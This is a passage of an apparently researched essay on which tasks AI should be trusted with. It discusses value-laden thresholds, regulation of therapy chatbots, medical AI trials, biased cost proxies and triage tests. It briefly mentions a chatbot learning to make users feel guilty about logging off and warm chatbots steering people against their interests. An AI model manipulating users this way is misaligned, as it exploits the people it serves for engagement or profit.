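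A rule would need some way to measure how value-laden a task is. One usable test starts with a panel that includes people who would suffer from each kind of error. The organisers give everyone the same facts, then ask each member separately what the system should predict and how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed case. The formula converts each member's answer about false alarms into a threshold. The organisers can then run the system on real cases and measure the share of decisions that change depending on whose answers it uses. A larger share means the task is more value-laden.

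Two examples with invented numbers show how the test might work. For a fraud detector, some panel members think a missed fraud is as bad as a wrongly blocked payment, and others think it is four times as bad, so their thresholds range from 0.5 down to 0.2. If nearly every payment scores below 0.2 or above 0.5, the disagreement hardly matters. For a bail score, one member thinks jailing a harmless person is four times as bad as releasing someone who is rearrested, and another thinks the opposite, so their thresholds are 0.8 and 0.2. If most defendants score between those figures, most decisions depend on which member's threshold is used.

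A task can become less value-laden as prediction improves, because more cases score near 0 or 1 and fewer fall in the disputed range. But better prediction doesn't help when the panel disagrees about what to predict.

One weakness of the test is that its result depends on who sits on the panel. Another is that in practice people seldom agree on all the facts, as the pathologists found with their slides. A chatbot's reply also has no threshold, so the panel would have to compare possible replies instead. It would be cheaper to look for disagreement among AI models, much as Zhang and colleagues did, but models with similar training may agree on questions that divide the public. Deciding how much disagreement is too much is also a value judgement, but people could at least make it openly, and once for a whole class of uses.

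### Letting people set the values

Another objection is that AI could take on value-laden tasks if people set the values and AI supplied only the probabilities. In 1956, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey similarly argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and never accept or reject them. Rudner had already countered that a scientist who reports a probability of, say, 30% has accepted the hypothesis that this figure is right, and could be wrong about that too.

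Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence in a claim isn't the same as accepting it. Johnson suggests that this defence may suit computers better than scientists, because computers can come closer to calculating probabilities consistently. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but rebuilds it for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by looking at the form in which they have to communicate their results.

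Engineers can largely separate prediction from value judgement, whoever wins the philosophical argument. Elkan recommends training a classifier on the data as they are, taking its probability estimates, and only then weighing how bad each kind of error would be. A clinic that works this way can later change its decision threshold without retraining the classifier. The certification scheme in *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) applies the same principle by requiring a legitimate public process to set an acceptable failure rate before anyone can certify a system. Regulators can audit that rate, and the people it affects can challenge it.

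The public might like a line drawn at value judgements. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) note that people generally resist the idea of AI making moral decisions. But in their five studies, people rated AI more highly than humans at upholding moral rules that others had set, because they were less likely to suspect it of ulterior motives. The studies measured what people think of AI in this role, not how well it applies the rules.

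The division of labour works best when people agree on the outcome to predict, can measure it, and receive the probability in time to make their own decision. Flood warnings come close to meeting these conditions. Forecasters can estimate the chance that a river will burst its banks, and a town can decide how high that chance must be to justify an evacuation.

Leaving predictions to AI and value judgements to people fails when people disagree about what the AI should predict. Suppose that two defendants each have a 40% chance of committing a crime if released. Police arrest half of offenders in the first man's heavily patrolled neighbourhood, but only a quarter in the second man's. A perfect predictor of rearrest would give the first man a score of 20% and the second a score of 10%. A judge who detains anyone above 15% would jail the first man and release the second, although they are equally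 likely to offend. The judge could move the threshold, but the score would still rate the first man as twice as risky as the second.

People may also fail to make the judgements left to them. The makers of COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use, describe it as a tool for assessment and leave the interpretation to practitioners. This makes sense in principle, because a judge could use the same score to refuse bail or to decide who should get help to stay out of trouble, and a false alarm is much worse in the first case. But Johnson cites research in which risk scores swayed judges' rulings, often in ways that widened the gaps between groups. If a judge simply follows the score, the developers' choices replace the court's.

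Even deciding whether to use a predictor requires someone to weigh errors. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how children's lives would turn out, which produced weak predictions. Officials who wrongly conclude that lives are unpredictable may miss chances to make policy more effective, while those who wrongly conclude the opposite may waste public money and harm the people they meant to help. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) draws a more hopeful lesson from such choices. Scientists have to decide, for example, whether cleaner data matter more than representative data, and this gives them some control even over a system whose inner workings they can't follow.

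A value-laden task still requires a value judgement when AI is kept out of it. A judge without a risk score still weighs the harm of jailing someone needlessly against the harm of a new crime, but never has to state how much weight each gets. Some experts defend risk scores because they think unaided judges would probably be more biased. This is a serious problem for a strict ban, and a reason to prefer the division of labour where it can work.

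It is harder to see how drawing the line at value judgements could work for chatbots that give advice. A woman who asks whether to report her brother to the police gets an answer in which the chatbot has already weighed loyalty against other people's safety. She can ask for the arguments on each side, or tell it what matters most to her. But the chatbot doesn't give her a separate probability that she can apply her own values to, and she may not realise that its answer depended on values.

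## The case for judging each use by its stakes and tested results

A third view would allow a use of AI if tests show that it does more good than what people would realistically have otherwise, at an acceptable risk. On this view, it matters whether the woman deciding whether to report her brother has a sensible friend to ask or has nobody. That difference has no bearing under the split or the rule against value judgements. Whether the task is emotional or value-laden doesn't matter in itself. The same standard would apply to a breathing exercise, a bail score and a talk with a suicidal person, but the last two would need much stronger evidence, because somebody could lose their freedom or their life through a mistake.

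### Compared with what?

The alternative to a bail score is a judge deciding without one, but the alternative to AI emotional support is harder to identify. *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing paper from the US Food and Drug Administration, reports that 57.8 million American adults have a mental illness and that they often don't get consistent treatment. Among people who received any medical care, the share with a mental health diagnosis rose from 13.5% in 2019 to 18.9% in 2023. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used large language models said they had used one for their mental health.

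These figures show a lot of unmet need, but they don't show what chatbot users would have done otherwise, and the case for a chatbot can depend on that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot improves people's mood by 3 points compared with no help, while talking to a friend improves it by 4 and seeing a therapist by 8. The table shows the total effect on 1,000 users, depending on what they gave up to use the chatbot.

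| Would have had no help | Would have talked to a friend | Would have seen a therapist | Total change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 200 | 100 | +1,400 |
| 300 | 400 | 300 | −1,000 |

In the first row, 700 people gain 3 points each, 200 lose 1 and 100 lose 5. In the second row, the same chatbot would have the same trial result but does more harm than good, because it mostly replaces something better.

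The mix of users can also change once the chatbot is available. *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* argues that asking another person for sympathy is often an imposition, and that people who can get it from a machine at any hour will stop asking each other for it and stop giving it. If so, a chatbot could pass its test when most of its users had nobody to turn to, and then contribute to more people being in that position. That is a prediction, but a trial that compares users with people on a waiting list for a few weeks could not detect such a change.

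Crisis lines raise a related problem, because callers share a limited number of counsellors. *When AI Listens First* (2026) models a helpline where callers talk to an AI system first and it passes some of them on to a person. In the model, making the AI better at spotting danger or offering support doesn't always improve outcomes once waiting times and abandoned calls are counted. This might be because a more alert system passes on more callers, which lengthens the queue, and somebody in real danger may then hang up. So a helpline would need to test the whole service, including the queue.

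### Is comfort from a machine worth anything?

The argument from alternatives works only if a chatbot's sympathy is better than nothing. In February 2024, Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues argued in *In praise of empathic AI* that it can be. They ask how a machine's expressions of empathy affect the person who receives them, and leave aside whether the machine can really feel empathy. They suggest that people can feel cared for by software, just as they can become absorbed in a television character they know to be fictional. They also cite research in which people disclosed more to a virtual agent than to a person, because they worried less about being judged, and felt just as good after confiding in a chatbot as after confiding in a person.

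Inzlicht and colleagues' more unusual argument is that human empathy has faults that a machine may lack. People tire of empathising, avoid doing it for strangers, favour their own ethnic or religious group, and bend the rules for someone they feel sorry for. The researchers found none of these tendencies when they gave ChatGPT prompts based on classic psychology experiments. This informal check looked only at what a chatbot writes, so it provides little evidence of whether people benefit from reading it.

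Inzlicht and colleagues also concede several risks. People who get used to tireless sympathy may find their friends disappointing, and people who let AI write their condolences may get worse at writing them, just as drivers who rely on GPS may lose their sense of direction. A company could use a chatbot's warmth to steer people against their own interests. Unconditional support could encourage someone who wants to exploit a partner. All of these harms would count against a use of AI in a test that ran long enough and measured them.

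Supporters of judging each use by its stakes and results insist that users must know they are talking to a machine, and experiments suggest that this knowledge affects how people respond. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote empathic replies to the participants' own emotional situations, and the researchers labelled each reply as written by a person or an AI. Participants rated the replies with a human label as more empathic and supportive, and those replies produced more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. The gap held across language models, reply lengths and delays, and came mainly from replies that stressed sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. When participants wanted emotional engagement, they consistently chose a human.

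Because AI wrote every reply, these studies isolate the effect of the label but can't show whether AI or people write better replies. Other experiments have compared the writing. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of the research, concludes that readers rate AI's language as more empathic than people's, but rate text as less empathic if they think AI wrote it. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026) points out that claims of AI's superiority rest on replies to short emotional passages. Such replies are weak evidence of how well AI responds to the same unhappy person over dozens of conversations.

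Because of the label effect, anyone judging chatbots by results should tell test participants when a reply comes from an AI. If a company hides the source, its results don't show how people would respond to a chatbot sold honestly. But the lower ratings don't show that the replies are worthless. Rubin and colleagues compared an AI label with a human label, while someone alone at three in the morning may be choosing between an AI's reply and none.

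Anat Perry, who made the case against machine empathy mentioned earlier, co-wrote the study, and one of its findings, which a product trial would miss, supports her side. Participants who suspected that AI had helped with a supposedly human reply found it less empathic. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) suggests this may be because a friend's sympathy is normally evidence of how close we are and whether the friend will be there later. If sympathetic messages become easy to produce, even sincere ones may mean less, including to people who never use a chatbot.

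### Europe's risk tiers

The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do. It bans a few practices and sets demanding requirements for a longer list of "high-risk" uses. Some other systems, including most chatbots, mainly have to disclose that they are AI, and the Act leaves most remaining software alone. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the amendment to 27 July 2026. The table gives the current dates for the requirements.

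| Use of AI | Treatment under the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring emotions from faces or voices at work or in education | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | February 2025 |
| Inferring emotions from faces or voices elsewhere | High-risk | December 2027 |
| Helping a judge to interpret facts or apply the law to a case | High-risk | December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need outside assessment | High-risk | August 2028 |
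| Chatting with someone for company | Users must know it is AI | August 2026 |

High-risk systems must meet requirements that include risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. This is close to judging a use by its stakes, but the Act mostly assigns risk tiers in advance, by purpose and setting. The maker of an AI system for courts doesn't have to show that judges decide better with it. The rules for medical devices come closer to the third view, because a separate EU law requires clinical evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks.

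The Act's ban on emotion recognition partly follows the split between objective and emotional tasks, since it stops an employer from using AI to read feelings, while the Act lets a court use AI to help interpret evidence. But the ban applies only at work and in education, and it covers reading people's feelings, not comforting them. The Act also defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so software that looks for despair in typed messages seems to fall outside the ban.

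The Act's preamble justifies the ban mainly by doubts about whether such systems work reliably across cultures and individuals, and by the power employers and schools hold over people. Both reasons are consistent with judging uses by their stakes and results, but the ban still applies if a company proves its software works. The Act also bans some kinds of social scoring, so Europe's strictest tier isn't limited to emotional tasks.

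### How the FDA handles therapy software

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. By September 2026, according to MedTech Dive, the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images. The agency said in its 2025 briefing that it had authorised no AI device of any kind for mental health.

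In August 2026 the agency asked for comments on how it should assess generative devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the proposal would rate risk on one scale for what the software does, from giving information to acting by itself, and another for what could happen if someone relied on a wrong output. Neither scale depends on whether the task is emotional. A program that marks hopeless-sounding passages for a therapist to check would score low on the first scale, although Illinois forbids it, while a program that changed a patient's insulin dose by itself would score high on both.

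A generative system can receive and produce too many different sentences for anyone to test them all. In a paper, the FDA therefore suggests assessing such systems somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, through exams, supervision and public reporting. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product's release if the product is monitored more closely afterwards. These are only questions so far, and the paper is not draft guidance.

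A pilot programme called TEMPO already makes a similar trade by exempting companies from authorisation before release while they collect data on how their products perform. MedTech Dive reports that one participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy (a structured treatment for anxiety and depression) through phone calls with an AI voice, while a clinician oversees the service. This service would probably break the Illinois Act. *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, by the consultancy Innolitics, notes that Limbic has published peer-reviewed studies, but that the public record doesn't show exactly what evidence the FDA reviewed.

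The largest gap is general chatbots. Their makers don't offer them as treatment, so they fall outside the FDA's review however many people confide in them. Even when users treat their own depression with a chatbot, its maker doesn't have to produce the evidence required of a company that wants to treat depression.

### Utah's bargain

Utah permits mental health chatbots and imposes duties on their suppliers. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), in force since May 2025, covers generative chatbots that hold conversations like those a client would have with a therapist, if the supplier says they can help with mental health or a reasonable person would think so. It excludes scripted material such as guided meditations, so it would not cover most breathing exercises.

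The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before a user's first session, after any gap of more than seven days, and whenever the user asks. Suppliers may not sell users' messages or health information, or use what users type to choose which outside products to advertise to them. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500.

Testing comes in as part of a bargain. A supplier facing a claim of unlawful or unprofessional conduct under the state's licensing law has a defence if it filed a written safety policy with the state and followed it. Among other things, the policy must:

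- involve licensed therapists in developing and reviewing the chatbot;
- provide for a response in real time when someone is in acute physical danger;
- put users' mental health ahead of engagement and profit;
- describe tests, before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that the chatbot poses "no greater risk" than therapy with a licensed professional.

The rule about engagement is meant to prevent misalignment harm, such as a chatbot learning to make people feel guilty about logging off. But the supplier runs the tests, and can skip them if it is willing to give up the defence.

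The comparison with a licensed therapist also differs from the one the third view calls for. It is stricter for people who have no therapist, since a chatbot could be riskier than therapy and still much better than nothing. It is laxer in one respect, because a harmless chatbot that helped nobody might pass. The policy must provide for efficacy reviews, but the law sets no minimum benefit.

Utah's Office of AI Policy also lets companies try out new technology under customised oversight while officials work out what rules it needs (Banta, 2026, *Utah is studying AI in the wild today*).

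### What a test can miss

Rare disasters are the hardest harms for a trial to detect. Suppose 300 people use a chatbot in a trial and none of them comes to serious harm. If each person's true chance of serious harm were about 1%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no cases (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). So the trial can't comfortably rule out a rate of 1 in 100, which would mean 10,000 people seriously harmed if a million used the product. Under the statistical "rule of three", when a trial of n people finds no cases, the rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 people. Detecting slow harms, such as drifting away from friends over two years, takes a long trial as well as a large one.

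Monitoring after release can reach those numbers, which is the best argument for the FDA's proposed trade. But it makes the first users part of an experiment, and some may not realise it. It will also miss harms that leave no record, such as the harm to the drinker who was glad of his chatbot's bad advice.

A product can also change after it passes. Many companies build on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that often belongs to another firm, and an update to that model can change how a therapy chatbot talks even if the chatbot's maker changes nothing. The FDA would evaluate the finished product, and Covington reports that the agency is asking how manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer who spoke to MedTech Dive, expects the agency to rely heavily on companies to report changes themselves. Retesting every version would be safer but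 slow, and might keep an improved version from people who need it.

Companies also have some say in what counts as success. A firm that can choose whether to measure how users feel after a session or how they are doing six months later has a reason to prefer the first, because it is quicker to measure and probably makes the product look better. A regulator could fix the outcome in advance, but companies will then train their products towards it. The two mental health companies in TEMPO can also join a Medicare payment scheme that rewards better patient outcomes. That is sensible, but it gives them a financial reason to improve whatever the scheme measures, which is only a proxy for how patients are doing.

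Choosing the outcome is also a value judgement. A chatbot might make 95 of every 100 lonely users somewhat happier but lead the other five to give up on seeing people. Everyone could accept those figures and still disagree about whether to allow it. Some would say the 95 are adults who can decide for themselves, and others that no number of slightly happier users makes up for five people becoming recluses. The trial can't settle that disagreement, just as Elkan's formula couldn't determine how many false alarms a clinic should accept to avoid missing a disease.

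Supporters of testing can reply that regulators face the same question whenever they approve a drug with serious side effects, and must at least answer it in public. That reply is fair for a medicine with one main purpose but harder to apply to a companion chatbot. Users may want distraction, romance or someone to practise an argument with, and a regulator would have to decide which of those counts as a benefit before anyone could measure it.

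## Medical AI

Hospitals and insurers use AI to find tumours, diagnose diseases, ration care and answer patients' messages. Most of this work counts as objective if tasks are divided into objective and emotional ones, although people argue much more about how to ration care than about whether a scan shows a tumour. If objective tasks were safe, most of the harm from medical AI should come from answering messages.

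### Finding cancers

The best evidence on AI that finds disease comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms. In a trial called MASAI, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this routine or to screening with AI support. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the software scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas.

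The table gives the final results, from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

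Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the true difference could plausibly be anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's goal of ruling out a 20% rise, but it doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, despite AusDoc's title. There is stronger evidence that screening with AI caught a larger share of cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, adds that AI support increased the number of cancers found at screening by 29% and reduced radiologists' reading by 44%.

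Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some tumours would never have caused harm. The panel thinks the extra cancers were mostly worth finding, since most were invasive but still small and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but MASAI tested the accuracy of screening, and its results don't show whether fewer women will die.

About 15 of every 1,000 women without cancer get a false alarm, which can lead to weeks of anxiety and an invasive test. The rate was the same in both groups, so AI roughly preserved the Swedish programme's existing trade-off between false alarms and missed cancers. The people running the programme also learn about many of its mistakes, because a missed cancer usually grows until somebody notices it.

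### Diagnosing written cases

In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses cases by asking for information and ordering tests. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were correct in 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

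*AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) criticised an earlier version of the study for testing only 21 physicians and denying them textbooks and colleagues. The newer figures suggest that the lack of textbooks explains part of the gap, but not all of it. The physicians still worked alone, whereas a hospital would normally pass its hardest cases to specialists. The lack of specialists is a weaker explanation for the result on ordinary emergency cases.

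Simulated cases leave out much of what makes diagnosis difficult. Real patients can forget which pills they take, play down their drinking or get worse while waiting for a scan. The published cases also all end in a diagnosis, while many people who see a doctor have nothing seriously wrong with them. A system could do very well on such cases and still send many healthy people for pointless tests. The study didn't measure whether patients would have fared better, and Microsoft plans to find out more by having real patients use the system at a Boston hospital. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports on an earlier study that had already moved some way toward real-world testing.

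Microsoft also tested a version of MAI-DxO designed to keep costs down, which scored 81% on the hard cases. Somebody has to decide whether cheaper testing is worth two more wrong diagnoses in every hundred, so diagnosis also involves values, though only slightly. Both the split between objective and emotional tasks and the rule against value judgements would probably allow AI to diagnose patients, and its good results don't support one over the other.

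### Cost as a proxy for need

Limiting AI to objective tasks would allow it both to detect disease and to allocate care. A rule against AI making value judgements would still let it detect disease, which gives a doctor information about a patient, but would restrict its use in allocation, where helping one patient often means another gets less help.

The best-known failure is a program that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses and easier access to appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, examined its scores for about 50,000 patients at one large hospital. It went wrong as follows:

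1. The hospital wanted to help the patients with the greatest health needs, but it had no single measure of need.
2. The developers trained the program to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Sick people usually cost more, so this seemed a sensible proxy.
3. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they found it harder to get care.
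4. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score.
5. The hospital automatically put forward the top 3% of scores. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8.

Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients the hospital put forward. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would have been 46.5% if equally sick patients had been equally likely to be put forward. The program did not use race as an input, so deleting race would have changed nothing.

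The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias: Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with health, which reduced this gap by 84%. New York's regulators told UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the program, to either show that the program didn't discriminate or stop using it.

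This was a misalignment harm in a task that the split would class as objective. The task didn't involve anyone's feelings, and its output was a number that the hospital could later compare with a bill. The case fits the rule against value judgements less well than people often assume. The harm didn't come from a disagreement about values, since hardly anyone who knew the facts would have argued that Black patients should have to be sicker to get help. A defender of the rule could answer that choosing cost as the target was a value judgement, because hospitals also run these schemes to save money. That is partly true, but the researchers greatly reduced the harm by changing the target while leaving the decision to the program.

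The case also shows a difficulty with judging each use by tested results. The program predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so it would have passed a test of what its developers built it to do. Only a comparison with patients' actual health revealed the problem.

### Counting five years of a new liver

Ranking people for a transplant involves a much deeper dispute about values. In 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which manages organ donation in the UK, introduced a statistical score for offering donated livers to adults. The score estimates how much longer each patient would live with the liver than without it, counting only the next five years. The table uses invented numbers to show how that limit affects two patients.

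| Patient | Years of life without a transplant | Years of life with one | Full gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 3 | 40 | 37 | 2 |
| Aged 62 | 1 | 15 | 14 | 4 |

The score used to rank UK patients for liver transplants gives about the same credit to anyone likely to live for five years after the operation. The ranking therefore depends mainly on how soon each patient would die without a transplant, and younger patients tend to survive longer without one. *Effect of Recipient Age on Prioritisation for Liver Transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) found that the score favoured older patients over younger ones.

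Someone who wants to save whoever would die first may think the 62-year-old should get the liver, while someone who counts years of life will choose the 30-year-old. They could disagree this way even if they accepted every figure in the table, so the task depends heavily on values. There is a practical reason to limit how far ahead to forecast, because longer forecasts are less reliable, but the limit also settled much of the moral question while looking like a statistical detail.

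The liver transplant score is probably the best medical example for people who want AI kept out of value judgements. Their rule would have treated the score as a problem, while a rule separating objective tasks from emotional ones would not. But without the score, someone would still have to make the judgement. Under the previous system, transplant centres had much more freedom to choose among their own patients, and outsiders would have struggled to learn why one patient got a liver before another. Researchers could study the score's five-year limit because the scoring method was public.

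### Turning a forecast into a cut-off

Some US insurers use software to predict how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth over a tool called nH Predict. They alleged that the company used it to override doctors and stop paying for care too early. According to the lawsuit, patients won more than 90% of appeals against these refusals, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. UnitedHealth says the tool helps staff to plan care and doesn't decide what the company will pay for. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract go ahead. Humana, another insurer, has faced a similar lawsuit over the same tool.

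The 90% figure probably overstates how often refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its decisions. The timing suggests a link but doesn't prove that nH Predict caused the rise.

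A forecast can be accurate and still be a bad rule for ending payment. Suppose a tool correctly gives the median stay for patients like a particular woman. A nurse could use the figure to help plan her return home, but an insurer that treated it as a limit would stop paying too early for the roughly half of such patients who need to stay longer. Testing the forecast's accuracy, as one might under the third view, would not reveal this problem, because the harm would come from how the insurer used the number. If managers knew that use of the tool was cutting off payment for people who still needed care, and were content with the savings, the harm would be closer to misuse than to misalignment.

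### Deciding how urgent a case is

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice to the public, including how soon to see a doctor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested it on 60 written cases. Each case had 16 variations, which changed the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether the message included a misleading remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". The tool had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department immediately.

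In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. The 64 responses came from only four written cases, which covered asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In an extra test on textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis, the tool missed none. It also recommended more care than necessary in 65% of the cases that patients could have managed at home.

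The tool may have got the facts wrong, or it may have got them right and weighed them badly. In one asthma case, it identified the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but treated the fact that the patient was "still speaking in full sentences" as reassuring. This looks like a mistake of weighing, if it was a mistake. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), another physician reviewed some of the disputed answers and did not agree that the asthma case had to go straight to an emergency department. The ketoacidosis misses look more like errors of fact. The tool recognised the condition but called it early or mild, and Ramaswamy and colleagues say that it is an emergency by definition.

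Fraile Navarro and colleagues also gave the four emergency cases to six other AI models. With the original exam-style question, the models missed 17% of emergencies. With a message that sounded like a real patient, they missed 50% when they replied in prose and 21% when they replied with a single letter. Every miss in prose was advice to see a doctor the same day, often with instructions to go to hospital if a reading was high or symptoms returned, but it was scored as a failure to send the patient to an emergency department. The advice may also have varied between formats, so the researchers can't attribute the whole difference to scoring. Still, a regulator who allowed models to miss at most 25% of emergencies could pass or fail the same models by changing the answer format, which is a serious practical problem for the third view.

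*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that chatbots differ in how they weigh danger. The researchers tested 15 chatbots on 112 written psychiatric cases. The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), and 97% of all their errors were overcautious. They ranked the cases by urgency in much the same order, but drew the lines between levels of urgency in different places. The researchers could improve the chatbots' accuracy by moving those lines, without making them miss more emergencies. This is what we would expect from the threshold formula if the chatbots had a reasonable idea of the danger but treated a false alarm as much less bad than a missed case.

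The chatbots missed a much smaller share of emergencies in the psychiatric test than ChatGPT Health did in the physical one. Limiting AI to objective tasks would still let it assess asthma but keep it out of psychiatric triage, which involves reading a person's state of mind. The tests used different products and cases, so they don't show that psychiatric triage is easier, but they are evidence against assuming that AI is safer at assessing physical illness than mental illness.

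ChatGPT Health also failed to show suicide alerts reliably. The tool was meant to show a banner with a crisis line to users at risk. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on a 27-year-old who had been thinking about an overdose. The banner appeared in all 16 variations when the message described only symptoms, but in none when it also included normal blood test results. Across 14 written cases about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in four. It appeared in one of the six cases in which the patient had thought of a method, and more reliably when the patient had not. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), one of the researchers called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk".

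No choice of threshold can explain that pattern. A system with a low threshold would show the banner to nearly everyone, and one with a high threshold would show it only to people in the greatest danger, but either would show it to the person in more danger whenever it showed it to the person in less. The tool either misjudged who was in danger or responded to something else in the messages. A normal blood test is no reason to withhold a crisis line, whatever someone thinks about false alarms. So this was an ordinary malfunction in an emotional task, and people could have detected it without agreeing about values.

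Mount Sinai reports that about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health within weeks of its release, and that this study was the tool's first independent safety evaluation. That supports the third view's demand for testing before launch. Such results also become outdated quickly. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer models on respiratory questions and found that ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk cases, and Grok 4.1 in 11.

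### Empathy in replies to patients

Answering a worried patient kindly is emotional work, and in written tests AI does it well. *AI Chatbots Versus Human Healthcare Professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies that compared the empathy of replies from chatbots and health professionals. Raters found the chatbots significantly more empathic in 13 of the studies, while the other two, both in dermatology, favoured the humans. Across the 13 studies with usable data, chatbots scored an average of 0.87 standard deviations higher, or about two points on a ten-point scale. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen chatbot reply would have about a 73% chance of being rated more empathic than a randomly chosen human one.

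One of the best-known studies in this field, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), used 195 questions from a public forum where doctors volunteer answers. Raters judged 45% of ChatGPT's replies empathic or very empathic, compared with 5% of the doctors'. This comparison may overstate AI's advantage, because the doctors' replies averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's averaged 211. A volunteer who types two sentences between other commitments may be much warmer in person, where tone of voice and pauses can also convey empathy.

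Most raters in the pooled studies were health professionals or members of the public judging replies to someone else. A frightened patient might respond differently, especially after learning that AI wrote the reply. Rubin and colleagues found that people find the same words less supportive when they know AI wrote them. The pooled studies used ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024, so they may understate how well current models write.

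These results weaken the claim that AI is bad at emotional tasks, but they don't show that empathetic replies help patients. Rated empathy is a proxy for that benefit, just as cost was a proxy for need, and a company that trained a chatbot to raise it might get longer and more soothing replies without making patients any healthier. A gentle message that tells someone with severe asthma to wait until tomorrow could score higher than a curt one that sends them to hospital. Researchers would have to follow the patients who received the gentler replies to find out whether those replies were better for them.

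## Risk scores in courts and welfare offices

A false alarm from software can do much more damage to a defendant or benefit claimant than to a patient, because a flagged patient usually gets more care, while a flagged defendant or claimant is more likely to be jailed or billed. Limiting AI to objective tasks would still allow this work, since the output is a number and the job doesn't involve comforting people. The public seems fairly relaxed about it too, as 70% of the Americans in the Pew survey accepted the use of AI to look for benefit fraud.

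### What a court's score predicts

A pretrial risk score, used in bail decisions, predicts whether a defendant will be rearrested or miss a court date. A sentencing score estimates how likely a convicted person is to reoffend, often within two years.

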